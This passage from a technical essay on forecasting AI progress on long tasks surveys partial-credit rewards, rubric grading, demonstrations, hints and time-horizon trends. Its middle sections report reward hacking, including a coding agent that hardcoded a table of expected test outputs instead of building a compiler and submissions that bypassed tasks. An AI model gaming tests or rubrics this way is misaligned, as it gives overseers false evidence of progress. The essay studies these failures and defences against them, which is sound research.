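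In the 20-stage example, with a stage reliability of 60%, the outcome reward gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006. Averaging over *N* attempts multiplies the ratio by √*N*, so the signal would match the noise after about 27,000 attempts. Credit for the number of stages completed gives a ratio of about 1/√20, or 0.22, so about 20 attempts would be enough. These figures show only the rough scale of the difference because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

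With credit per segment, the effect of task length on the ratio depends on how the points are connected. If they are independent, the ratio rises with √*n*. If each depends on the one before, it stays roughly constant. If most points lie behind a bottleneck that the model rarely passes, the ratio can fall as fast as 1/√*n*.

Even with a strong signal, the model may not be learning about every stage. If it completes each stage 60% of the time, only 1% of attempts reach the tenth, so at first it learns almost entirely about the early stages. If training raises their reliability to 90%, 39% of attempts will reach the tenth stage and the model can start learning about it. But if the model can't do stage 12 at all, its progress will stop there.

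#### Results on synthetic tasks

Fu and colleagues first tested two tasks in which a program could check every point. One was a series of independent arithmetic puzzles. The other was a series of operations on a grid of numbers, each of which depended on the result of the one before. Models learned both tasks faster with credit per segment than with an outcome reward. This advantage grew with the length of the task, but more slowly for the grid, as the theorem predicts.

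They then used word problems with 8, 16 or 24 steps between the given facts and the answer. The table shows the share of these problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved after equal amounts of training.

| Training reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
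| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Giving credit for each segment helped most on the longer problems and didn't help on the shortest. Process rewards did badly throughout, probably because a step can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer, as when it restates the given facts.

The method was also sensitive to details. The runs in the table added the outcome reward to the credit for points. Without the outcome reward, the score on 24-step problems was only 6.3%. When the algorithm divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the score was 7.1%. We would expect this if GRPO exaggerates small differences in partial credit.

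#### Results on mathematics problems with almost no successes

The most relevant test used 382 hard mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter model had failed all 16 attempts at each problem, but had solved each at least once when given part of a reference solution. Fu and colleagues trained the model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, where its measured success rate was zero, and then tested it with a limit of about 16,000.

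| Training method | Success rate | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Process rewards | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Starting some attempts from part of a reference solution | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Point matching, reference order required | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Point matching, answer doesn't earn all points | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Full point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

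A success rate of 3.5% is still low, but it is high enough that ordinary training with an outcome reward could take over, because a group of eight attempts would now contain a success 14.8% of the time instead of 2.3%. During training with partial credit, about 95% of attempts gave the model something to learn from, compared with about 0.2% under the outcome reward.

Evidence is mixed on whether the answer must earn all the points. The rule clearly helped here, but at a training limit of about 8,000 tokens, the success rate was 3.9% with the rule and 4.1% without it. Requiring the model to follow the reference solution's order removed nearly all the benefit, which suggests that the model needed freedom to solve the problem in its own way.

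Point matching helped much less on problems that the model could already solve fairly often. On an ordinary set of held-out maths problems, it reached a success rate of 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for an outcome reward. On the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, it did slightly worse, at 53.5% against 56.0%.

All of these experiments used small models and tasks far shorter than a software project. The method also needs a reference solution, so it can train a model on theorems with known proofs or papers with published code, but not on open problems. It could still help with open problems if skills learned on solved ones transfer.

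### Results with agents

GRPO reinforces the useless steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method meant to separate the two. After a success, HCAPO shows the model how the attempt ended and measures how likely the model would then be to choose each earlier action. It divides each action's likelihood by the average for the attempt. An action with a ratio of 1.5 gets 1.5 times the usual credit, and one with a ratio of 0.5 gets half.

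With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on simulated household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on a simulated shopping website. The shopping attempts also became shorter, at about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8, and the extra calculation took only about 8% of training time. Another method, which groups attempts by the situations they pass through, did almost as well, with 90.8% on the household tasks and 72.8% on the shopping website.

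HCAPO wouldn't help with a task before the first success, because it multiplies each ratio by the final reward. If every attempt in a group scores zero, every action also gets zero. It helps with long tasks by making better use of the first few successes.

The same experiments also tested training with a critic, which learns to estimate value. On the household tasks, training with a critic scored slightly higher than GRPO for the 7-billion-parameter model (80.4% against 77.6%) but much lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter one (54.4% against 72.8%). Tan and colleagues took these baseline scores from earlier papers, so small differences may not mean much.

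In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared different rewards more directly. Their agents planned trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants, and a plan succeeded only if it met every requirement. The starting models succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. Training them to imitate about 1,200 successful attempts by a stronger model raised this to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning started from the resulting models.

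| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Credit for whole categories of requirements | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Credit for each requirement as well | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Detailed credit first, complete success later | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Rewarding only complete success was never the best choice, but it was always within about three points of the best. Partial credit therefore mattered little once models succeeded in 7% to 20% of attempts. Partial credit also did not make up for training on hard tasks alone. When the 3-billion-parameter model was rewarded first with detailed partial credit and later only for complete success, it reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy and hard trips, but only 25.9% after training on hard ones.

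Detailed credit may also hurt performance on other kinds of tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model that did best at planning trips was trained with detailed credit. It averaged 36.7% on unrelated questions that required searching Wikipedia, down from 41.9% before reinforcement learning. A model of the same size that got credit only for meeting whole categories of requirements averaged 42.9%.

KLong, which learned to replicate AI papers, is the best example of rubric rewards for research tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its score on PaperBench, but PaperBench also grades with rubrics, so some of the gain may come from satisfying rubrics better rather than replicating more results. Its small gains on software repair, where tests determine success, are consistent with this.

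### How models exploit partial credit

Partial credit gives a model more ways to score well without making progress. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score from a model that grades with a rubric as

score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias might favour long or confident answers. Training can then raise the score by increasing the bias instead of the quality.

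Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this while training a model to answer medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak grader with a much stronger one, and used three frontier models as an independent panel. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

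With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never made, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. In a paper replication, a grader might give credit for an experiment because its script exists, even though the experiment never ran.

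A stronger grader can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Even when a model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. *RubricArmor* (2026) also gives examples of poor answers that earn full marks under rubrics written by a language model.

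Tests have the same weakness. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features without adding new requirements.

On one task, which was to build a C compiler, the agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because its visible score was higher, so partial credit led the search away from genuine progress.

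Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but much of it may have arisen because the agents couldn't build the complete program. Either way, the visible score was misleading, especially on large projects. For every tenfold increase in code size, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

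### Hidden final checks and other defences

The best defence against cheating is a final check that the model can't see or influence. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Most projects came with tests that the model could see while working, but only hidden checks decided the result. Before including a project, the team had an agent search it for ways to cheat.

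Of 1,300 attempts, 13.8% included at least one step towards cheating, and 132 ended in a submission that bypassed the intended task. None of those 132 earned any reward. The share of attempts ending in such a submission ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are lower bounds, since the audit could find only cheating that left traces.

But those hidden checks were pass-or-fail, and no system passed more than 30% of the time. Training only on such checks would bring back the problem of rare success. It is more practical to train on partial credit, reward passing all the hidden checks more than any failed attempt, and stop training when the partial score rises but the pass rate on the hidden checks doesn't.

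Developers can also make partial credit harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same criteria each time. Within a step, all attempts at a task are still graded on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the rubric worked best.

Adding more visible tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Extra tests seem to help a model that can do the work but lacks feedback much more than one that lacks the ability.

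### How to tell real progress from a rising score

A rising partial score can be an early sign of success. In the 20-stage example, an agent with a stage reliability of 60% completes 7.5% of the stages on average and succeeds 0.0037% of the time. At 80% reliability, it completes 20% of the stages and succeeds 1.2% of the time. At 90%, it completes 40% of the stages and succeeds 12% of the time.

However, the average score can't show whether the last stage is possible. If the agent had 90% reliability on the first 19 stages but could never do the last, it would complete 38.9% of the stages on average instead of 39.5%. That is almost the same score, even though this agent would never finish the task and the original finishes it about once in eight attempts. Scores for each stage would show the difference, so a forecaster should ask for them and look for any stage that hasn't improved from one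 model to the next.

Models can make progress on many long tasks while completing few of them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 17 models on the benchmark of the same name, on which T1 had improved its average score. In 63% of attempts, the model made some progress without passing, and only 6.4% of attempts earned at least 95% of the available credit. Ten models completed no task perfectly. The models' rankings by average score and by tasks passed had a correlation of 0.74, so the average score was a useful but imperfect guide to which models passed the most tasks.

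Attempts that earned between 75% and 95% of the credit were nearly twice as common as passes. Li and colleagues expect such near-misses to be an early sign of later success. Kimi K2.6, for example, passed no tasks but scored up to 94% on one. Whether the next model passes that task depends on what the missing 6% is, which might be a formatting error or the hardest part of the task. A forecaster can test whether near-misses predict success by counting how many of earlier models' near-misses became passes in the next version.

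The most direct test of a partial score is to restart the model from unfinished work. Researchers can save some attempts with low partial scores and some with high ones, have the model continue from each many times, and use hidden checks to count how often it completes the task. If it finishes 20% of the time from work that scored 80%, but only 2% of the time from work that scored 40%, the score measures real progress. If it finishes equally rarely from both, the higher score means little.

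Fu and colleagues used a similar test to choose instructions for their judge. They gave the model different amounts of a reference solution and checked whether the judge's scores rose with the model's chance of finishing. For tasks that can't be restarted midway, a forecaster can have a stronger grader or a human expert score the same attempts. If the original score keeps rising while the independent one stays flat, as happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, the rise shouldn't change the forecast.

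## Learning from demonstrations and reference solutions

Progressive point matching uses a known solution only to grade attempts. A known solution can also change what a model practises, and developers use it in three main ways:

- Imitation: the model trains to produce the same steps as the demonstrator.
- Backward starts: attempts begin near the end of the known solution, and the starting point moves back as the model improves.
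- Hints: the model sees part of the solution during training and later has to work without it.

Imitation and backward starts need a demonstration, which is a record of the steps someone took. Hints need only a reference solution, such as a finished proof or program.

Suppose developers have a demonstration of the 20-stage task and a saved state after every stage. A model that starts three stages from the end succeeds 0.6³ = 22% of the time instead of 0.0037%, and 98% of its groups of 16 attempts are usable. Training might raise its reliability on each of those stages to 90%. If the start then moves back three more stages, the model succeeds 0.6³ × 0.9³ = 16% of the time. If training raises its reliability on every new set of stages in the same way, its success rate never falls below about 4% as the start moves to the beginning, and it ends up completing the whole task 12% of the time. Salimans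 and Chen's program learned Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration this way.

### Why imitation drifts

A model can learn from every recorded step of a task, even if it could never finish the task itself. Most language-model agents learned by imitation as of October 2025, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025).

Most machine learning assumes that a model's answer to one question doesn't affect which question comes next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) pointed out that imitation learning violates this assumption. Suppose an agent edits the wrong file at step 12. The demonstrator never did that, so no recording shows how to notice the mistake or undo it. The agent is now in an unfamiliar situation, where further mistakes are more likely.

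In the worst case, an agent's first mistake spoils every later step, and the total error grows with the square of the task's length, as Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. If the chance of a first mistake is 0.1% per step, this agent averages about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. An agent that always recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2 bad steps.

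Real agents do drift. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that the situations software agents faced differed more and more from those of the experts they imitated as an attempt went on. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-G2*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate expert recordings of ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks on which Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO. The model completed 69% of tasks that required putting one object somewhere, but only 28% of those with two objects.

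One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm introduced by Ross and colleagues. The student acts, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the student gets into. In theory, errors then grow only in proportion to the task's length. Li and colleagues adapted this to software repair by letting the student and a stronger model take turns at random, with the stronger model acting less and less often. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, almost four points more than with the best alternative method.

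Lauffer and colleagues had the stronger model take over from the student permanently at a random point in the first 30 turns. The student then learned from the part after the takeover in each attempt that passed the tests. Students trained this way solved 13% to 14% more problems than those trained by ordinary imitation. But differences in test set-up can change scores by almost as much. A rival model scored 36.4% in this study's tests, compared with 40.2% in its developers' tests.

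Both methods need an expert who can respond to the student's mistakes. A stronger model can do this thousands of times, but a written record can't do it at all, and few human experts would want to fix thousands of half-broken projects.

### Starting near the end

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied backward starts to language-model agents in *Depth Before Breadth*, published in November. They trained the agents on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping website, using a two-stage reverse-to-forward curriculum.

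In the reverse stage, the model starts near the end of a recorded successful attempt. Once it succeeds often enough from there (60% of the time on ALFWorld and 78% on WebShop), the starting point moves back three steps, and this repeats until the model can complete most training tasks from the beginning. In the forward stage, the model starts at the beginning but chooses its own opening moves, and it trains on finishing the task from wherever they lead. The openings get longer over time, which takes the model further from the recorded route.

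The method also splits the credit for an attempt in two. The model makes eight openings, and then tries twice to finish from each distinct situation they reach. If *V* is the share of those tries that succeed, then

credit for an opening = its *V* − average *V* of the eight openings

Suppose there are eight openings, and the model tries twice to finish from the situation each one leads to. Both tries fail after six of the openings and succeed after the other two. The average success rate is 0.25, so the six bad openings each get −0.25 and the two good ones each get +0.75. Each try at finishing gets credit only relative to the other try from the same situation.

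Agent-G2 also starts attempts partway through an expert's recording, but it picks the starting point at random from a range. It adjusts this range for each group of tasks to keep the success rate near 50%, where outcomes vary most. By the end of training, nearly all attempts start from the beginning of the task. The table shows success rates for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
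|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Imitation of full recordings | 56.3% | 64.9% | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| GRPO without recordings | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| Reverse-to-forward curriculum | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Agent-G2 | 95.3% | 98.4% | 78.9% | 84.4% |

Both methods beat imitation and GRPO on both benchmarks. On WebShop, where attempts last at most 15 turns, imitation alone does nearly as well, as we would expect if drift grows with the length of the attempt.

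With the smaller model on WebShop, the reverse stage alone reached 68.8%. Adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%, and splitting the credit raised it to 80.2%. Late in the reverse stage, eight openings led to only 2.2 different situations on average, down from 4.1, so the model had learned to follow the recorded route closely. Early in the forward stage, the average rose to 6.7.

However, these benchmarks are a weak test of rare success, because GRPO already did well without recordings. The two-object tasks are the most relevant, since the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model completed none of them, but even there GRPO reached 53.5%. The reverse-to-forward curriculum reached 86.4% and Agent-G2 reached 94.7%, but both need a successful recording of every training task. ALFWorld attempts also last at most 50 turns.

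When no recording exists, a model's own failed attempts can provide starting points late in a task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, saved the full state of the computer's disk after every turn of a long coding task. After a failure, the model read the verifier's feedback, chose a saved state from before things went wrong and continued from there. On the DeepSWE benchmark, this raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved from 42.5% to 85.8%. It solved more tasks than four fresh attempts did and used about half as much text or less. But the model could see which tests had failed, so 85.8% isn't an unaided success rate.

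Liu and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on such restarts. Its unaided score rose from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only from 37.2% to 40.7% on DeepSWE. Ordinary GRPO on the same tasks lowered both scores. Restarts can therefore produce many more successes than the model later reproduces unaided.

### How much survives without the hint

A hint is easier to supply than a saved state, since it only changes what the model reads. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used hints on maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model on an equal mix of the problems with and without these openings. The table shows success rates on the hard problems after training, without hints.

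| Training | 256 hard problems only | With 256 easy problems added | With 1,000 easy problems added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 13.6% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| With hints | 15.5% | 14.3% | 14.0% |

The starting model solved these hard problems only 0.6% of the time. When the training set contained only hard problems, ordinary training did nearly as well as training with hints. Hints mattered much more when the set also included many easy problems, as real training sets usually do. Qu and colleagues explain that training tends to keep improving performance on tasks that already earn rewards, at the expense of those that don't. This is evidence against relying on transfer from easier tasks, although practice on AppWorld's easier chores seemed to help CANOPY with the harder ones.

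Imitating the full written solutions worked poorly, with a success rate of 2.0%. People write solutions for other people, in a style very unlike the model's reasoning, and copying that style disrupted its reasoning.

Practice with hints seems to help a model work without them because, when it goes back over the hinted steps, it learns how to reach similar points by itself. Qu and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat or revisit anything in the hint. It then did better with hints but worse without them.

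*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower limit on what survives:

*p* ≥ *p*ₕ × e^(−ρ)

Here *p* is the success rate without the hint and *p*ₕ is the rate with it. The reliance ρ is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the hint makes each of the model's successful attempts. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint, and the hint typically makes those successful attempts 10 times more likely, the success rate without it is at least 5%. If the hint makes them 1,000 times more likely, the lower bound falls to 0.05%.

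In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this reliance by giving less credit to successes that the hint made much more likely. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 595 maths problems, each of which it had failed 64 times. Without hints, it then succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% after ordinary training and 6.8% after their version of POPE. On other benchmarks, the corrected method did slightly better than POPE.

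With a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction removed nearly all the benefit on the hard problems, where the success rate was 1.3% with the correction and 6.1% with POPE. This is perhaps because a model that almost never succeeds without a hint gets almost no credit for succeeding with one. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time without a hint and 50% with one, the correction cuts the average credit for a hinted success to 1/500 of what it would otherwise be. But on other benchmarks, some uncorrected methods made the smaller models worse than ordinary training did, so neither approach is clearly better.

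In software repair, whether hints helped depended on the kind of hint. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds. Models trained with hints that named the code to change averaged 32.7% on three benchmarks when tested without hints, while models trained with hints that explained the idea behind a repair averaged 38.3%. Ordinary training reached 35.3% with twice as many attempts. Hints that named the code produced more successes during training, but they let the model skip the work of finding the fault. A high success rate with hints is therefore poor evidence that a model will soon succeed alone.

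Hints can help a forecaster measure a model that scores zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested models of different sizes with different amounts of help and fitted one curve to all the results. The curve predicted a large model's score without hints from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The prediction for a school maths benchmark was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while ordinary extrapolation was 13 points too low. Across several benchmarks and families of models, the typical error fell from 21 points to 4.3. These benchmarks all consist of questions with short answers, so the method might not work for long tasks.

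Accuracy also depended on the type of help. When the researchers showed the first part of a solution, accuracy hardly rose until they had shown most of the solution. When they showed the whole solution with random words missing, accuracy rose steadily as they restored the words. A model that doesn't improve when given the first half of a solution may therefore still be close to solving the problem.

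### Records of long work

The methods above mostly use recordings of short tasks, which are plentiful, but complete records of work that took days or weeks are much scarcer. The table compares the main sources. The cost of an expert recording is based on an assumed 40-hour task and pay of $100 an hour.

| Record | What it shows | What it usually omits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code history | Saved versions of a program, often with comments | Designs the developer tried and never saved; many of the reasons | Little, if the code is public |
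| Agent session | Every command and result, including dead ends | Tasks that agents can't complete; sometimes the model's reasoning | Computing, such as $20,000 for Carlini's compiler |
| Laboratory notebook | Materials, procedures and results, often including failures | Manual technique; why the scientist chose each experiment | Access to private records and the work of making them usable |
| Paid expert recording | Every action, and any reasons the expert gives aloud | Thoughts the expert doesn't voice | About $4,000 |
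| Published paper | The final method and results | Most failed experiments and the order of events | Little |

A thousand such expert recordings would cost $4 million, and more if some experts failed. That is expensive for a data set but much cheaper than trial and error, which costs $1.4 million for a model's first success at a single task in the 20-stage example. Cost is therefore a weak reason to expect a long delay on a valuable task that people can already do. Finding enough experts and getting them to explain their decisions may be harder than paying them.

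Dead ends matter because models drift into them. A developer might spend two days on a design, discover that it is too slow and delete it. The published code shows only the design that worked, so a model trained to imitate that code doesn't learn how the developer recognised the problem. A paper likewise reports the experiment that settled a question but not the twenty inconclusive ones.

Models can supply some of the missing steps. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with software repairs for which they had only the final code. An expert model compared each failed attempt with the correct repair and wrote a hint of about one sentence. The original model tried again with the hint, then trained on its own successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 43.0% to 51.2%, compared with 44.0% when it trained only on successes it had found without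 hints. Longer hints that laid out a plan worked less well.

Finished code can also provide starting points late in a task, even without a record of how the code was written. Developers can delete one part of a working program, have the model rebuild it, and then delete larger and larger parts. But the remaining code reveals most of the design, so the model learns to complete programs much better than it learns to plan them.

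### Stronger models as demonstrators

The cheapest way to get demonstrations for a weak model is to have a stronger model produce them. Imitating Claude accounted for most of KLong's improvement at reproducing AI papers, and Li and colleagues' small software agents learned from a model with 30 billion parameters. Once a leading model can complete a long task, other models may learn it quickly, so their progress is weak evidence of how fast the leading models will master new tasks.

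A leading model has no stronger model to copy, so it needs another source for its first success at a task. People can demonstrate tasks they know how to do. For a task that nobody has completed, the first success could come from very many attempts, from dividing the task into milestones, or from an expert and a model working together, as when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

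One success can then make the next ones much cheaper. If a company spends $1.4 million to get one success at the 20-stage task and saves the state after each stage, a group of 16 attempts at the last three stages costs only $120. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tested a similar idea on hard reasoning problems. A model trained to continue from the openings of earlier successful attempts also got better at solving problems from the beginning. It reached the same reward during training twice as fast as a model that first imitated those attempts, even counting the compute used to find them.

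Human corrections are another source of demonstrations for leading models. OpenAI's researchers, for example, often step in during the longer tasks they give to agents. Each intervention can show what an expert does in a situation the agent created, which ordinary recordings don't show. Companies whose staff use agents all day collect these corrections as a by-product.

### Whether demonstrations are likely to be enough

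For most long software projects, demonstrations will probably be enough to get training started. Public code provides many reference solutions, tests can check each part, and developers can save and restore the state of a project at almost any point. The main exceptions are projects that nobody can restart, such as a live migration with no copy of the old system, and designs unlike anything in the existing code.

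In AI research, demonstrations should help a lot with building experiments, reproducing papers and repairing training runs. Researchers routinely save the state of a training run, so a model can practise from just before a failure. Demonstrations are unlikely to be enough to teach a model to choose what to study. Papers rarely describe the ideas that researchers rejected, and even a good record of researchers' choices wouldn't let us check whether a model's choices are better.

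Demonstrations are least likely to be enough in laboratory science. A model can learn to plan standard experiments from notebooks and recordings, and frozen samples let it start some experiments partway through. But nobody can return a patient or an animal to an earlier state, and a record of how one drug succeeded doesn't show which molecule will work against another disease. Testing the choices of a model trained on such records would still take years.

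## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

A forecaster can combine these tests and remedies in seven steps:

1. Fix the task and its verifier. Write down what the model starts with, how much time, money and human help it may use, and whether one success is enough or it has to succeed, say, half the time.
2. Measure the success rate of the best available model. If every attempt fails, test the stages separately from saved states.
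3. Decide which obstacle applies: a missing check, rare success, or slow and expensive attempts.
4. Ask which remedy is available, such as milestones, partial credit or demonstrations, and whether anyone has a reason to pay for it.
5. Choose a reference class of past tasks that had the same obstacle.
6. State a range, such as the dates by which success has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.
7. Name in advance the observations that would change the range.

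OpenAI's goal of building an "automated research intern" shows why the first step matters. In September 2026, the company announced that it had reached this goal, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A prediction of such an intern would therefore have been right only if it meant a system that sometimes completes these tasks, rather than one that usually does.

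### How fast a near-zero success rate can rise

In the 20-stage example, the model fails each stage 40% of the time. The table shows what would happen at $50 per attempt, assuming that newer models halve this failure rate every six months.

| Time | Failure rate per stage | Success rate | Attempts per success | Cost per success | Usable groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 0.0037% | 27,000 | $1.4 million | 0.06% |
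| 6 months | 20% | 1.2% | 87 | $4,300 | 17% |
| 12 months | 10% | 12% | 8 | $410 | 87% |
| 18 months | 5% | 36% | 3 | $140 | Over 99% |

A team that made 1,000 attempts at the start would almost certainly see no successes and might conclude that the task was years away. Six months later, the team could begin training on the task directly, which would probably raise the success rate faster than the table shows. All the improvement before then would come from training on other tasks.

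Halving the failure rate every six months is slower progress than METR's trend suggests. If all stages take equally long, the number of stages that the model has a 50% chance of completing in a row rises from 1.4 to 3.1 after six months and 6.6 after a year. That number doubles in a little under six months, while METR's time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

The example assumes that the success rate falls exponentially with task length, whereas METR fits a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two curves on a collection of mathematical programming problems and found that they gave similar model rankings and time horizons. However, the curves can differ greatly on tasks far beyond the time horizon. For a task eight times as long as the 50% time horizon, the exponential curve gives a success rate of 0.4%, while METR's curve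 gives 11% if its steepness *b* is 1. A forecaster therefore can't work out a very small success rate from a time horizon, and has to measure it on the task or its stages.

The projection also fails if one stage doesn't improve. Suppose the model succeeds at one stage only 1% of the time and gets no better at it, while the other 19 improve as in the table. The success rate on the whole task would rise from one in 1.6 million to one in 740 within a year, but it could never exceed 1%. Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red followed this pattern until a new model recognised the floor switches.

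The hard-exploration games took between two and five years, so a forecaster has to decide whether a task is more like them or more like the table. Four things matter most:

- Pretrained knowledge: the Atari programs started with none. A model that has read thousands of accounts of similar work starts with some chance at most stages.
- Transfer: the table assumes that every stage gets better through practice on other tasks. If a stage needs a skill that no other task exercises, its failure rate may not fall at all.
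- Cost per attempt: at a success rate of 1.2%, one success costs $4,300 if an attempt costs $50, but $1.7 million if an attempt costs $20,000.
- Ability to restart: saved states let a team practise the weakest stage by itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a model that reaches that stage often.

If all four factors are favourable, one or two years is a reasonable central estimate for a task whose stages are already improving. If attempts are expensive, nobody can restart them, and one stage has a success rate near zero, the delays in the games are closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

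### Rival readings of the trend

Most forecasts of stage-by-stage improvement rest on METR's time horizons, and people disagree about how far to trust them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, using only the earlier data each time, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three measures, including METR's, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for older models. Progress was two to three times faster for reasoning models.

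Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data don't determine the exact rate. All three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

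One argument for a coming slowdown is that companies sped up progress by using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and that share can't grow forever. A forecast from early 2026 was that the doubling time would return to about seven months by the end of the year. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown, although a trend fitted over a long period would be slow to show a recent one. A careful forecaster can use both rates. Going from a 40-hour time horizon to 320 hours would take about 11 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one.

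In their statistical re-analysis of October 2026, Fithian and Drew Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth. Time horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the growth is a pattern in the results, not an assumption of the method. They question what a longer time horizon means. None of the tasks they analysed took people more than about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length in the same way beyond that. Difficulty could level off, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply.

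They also found that repeated runs on one task resemble each other far more than METR's curve implies. If runs were independent given task length, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This is further evidence that a time horizon is a poor guide to how a model will do on any one task.

The choice of tasks also affects the time horizon itself. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes this as a more important source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method, because only about 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

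#### Naam's comparison with internal data

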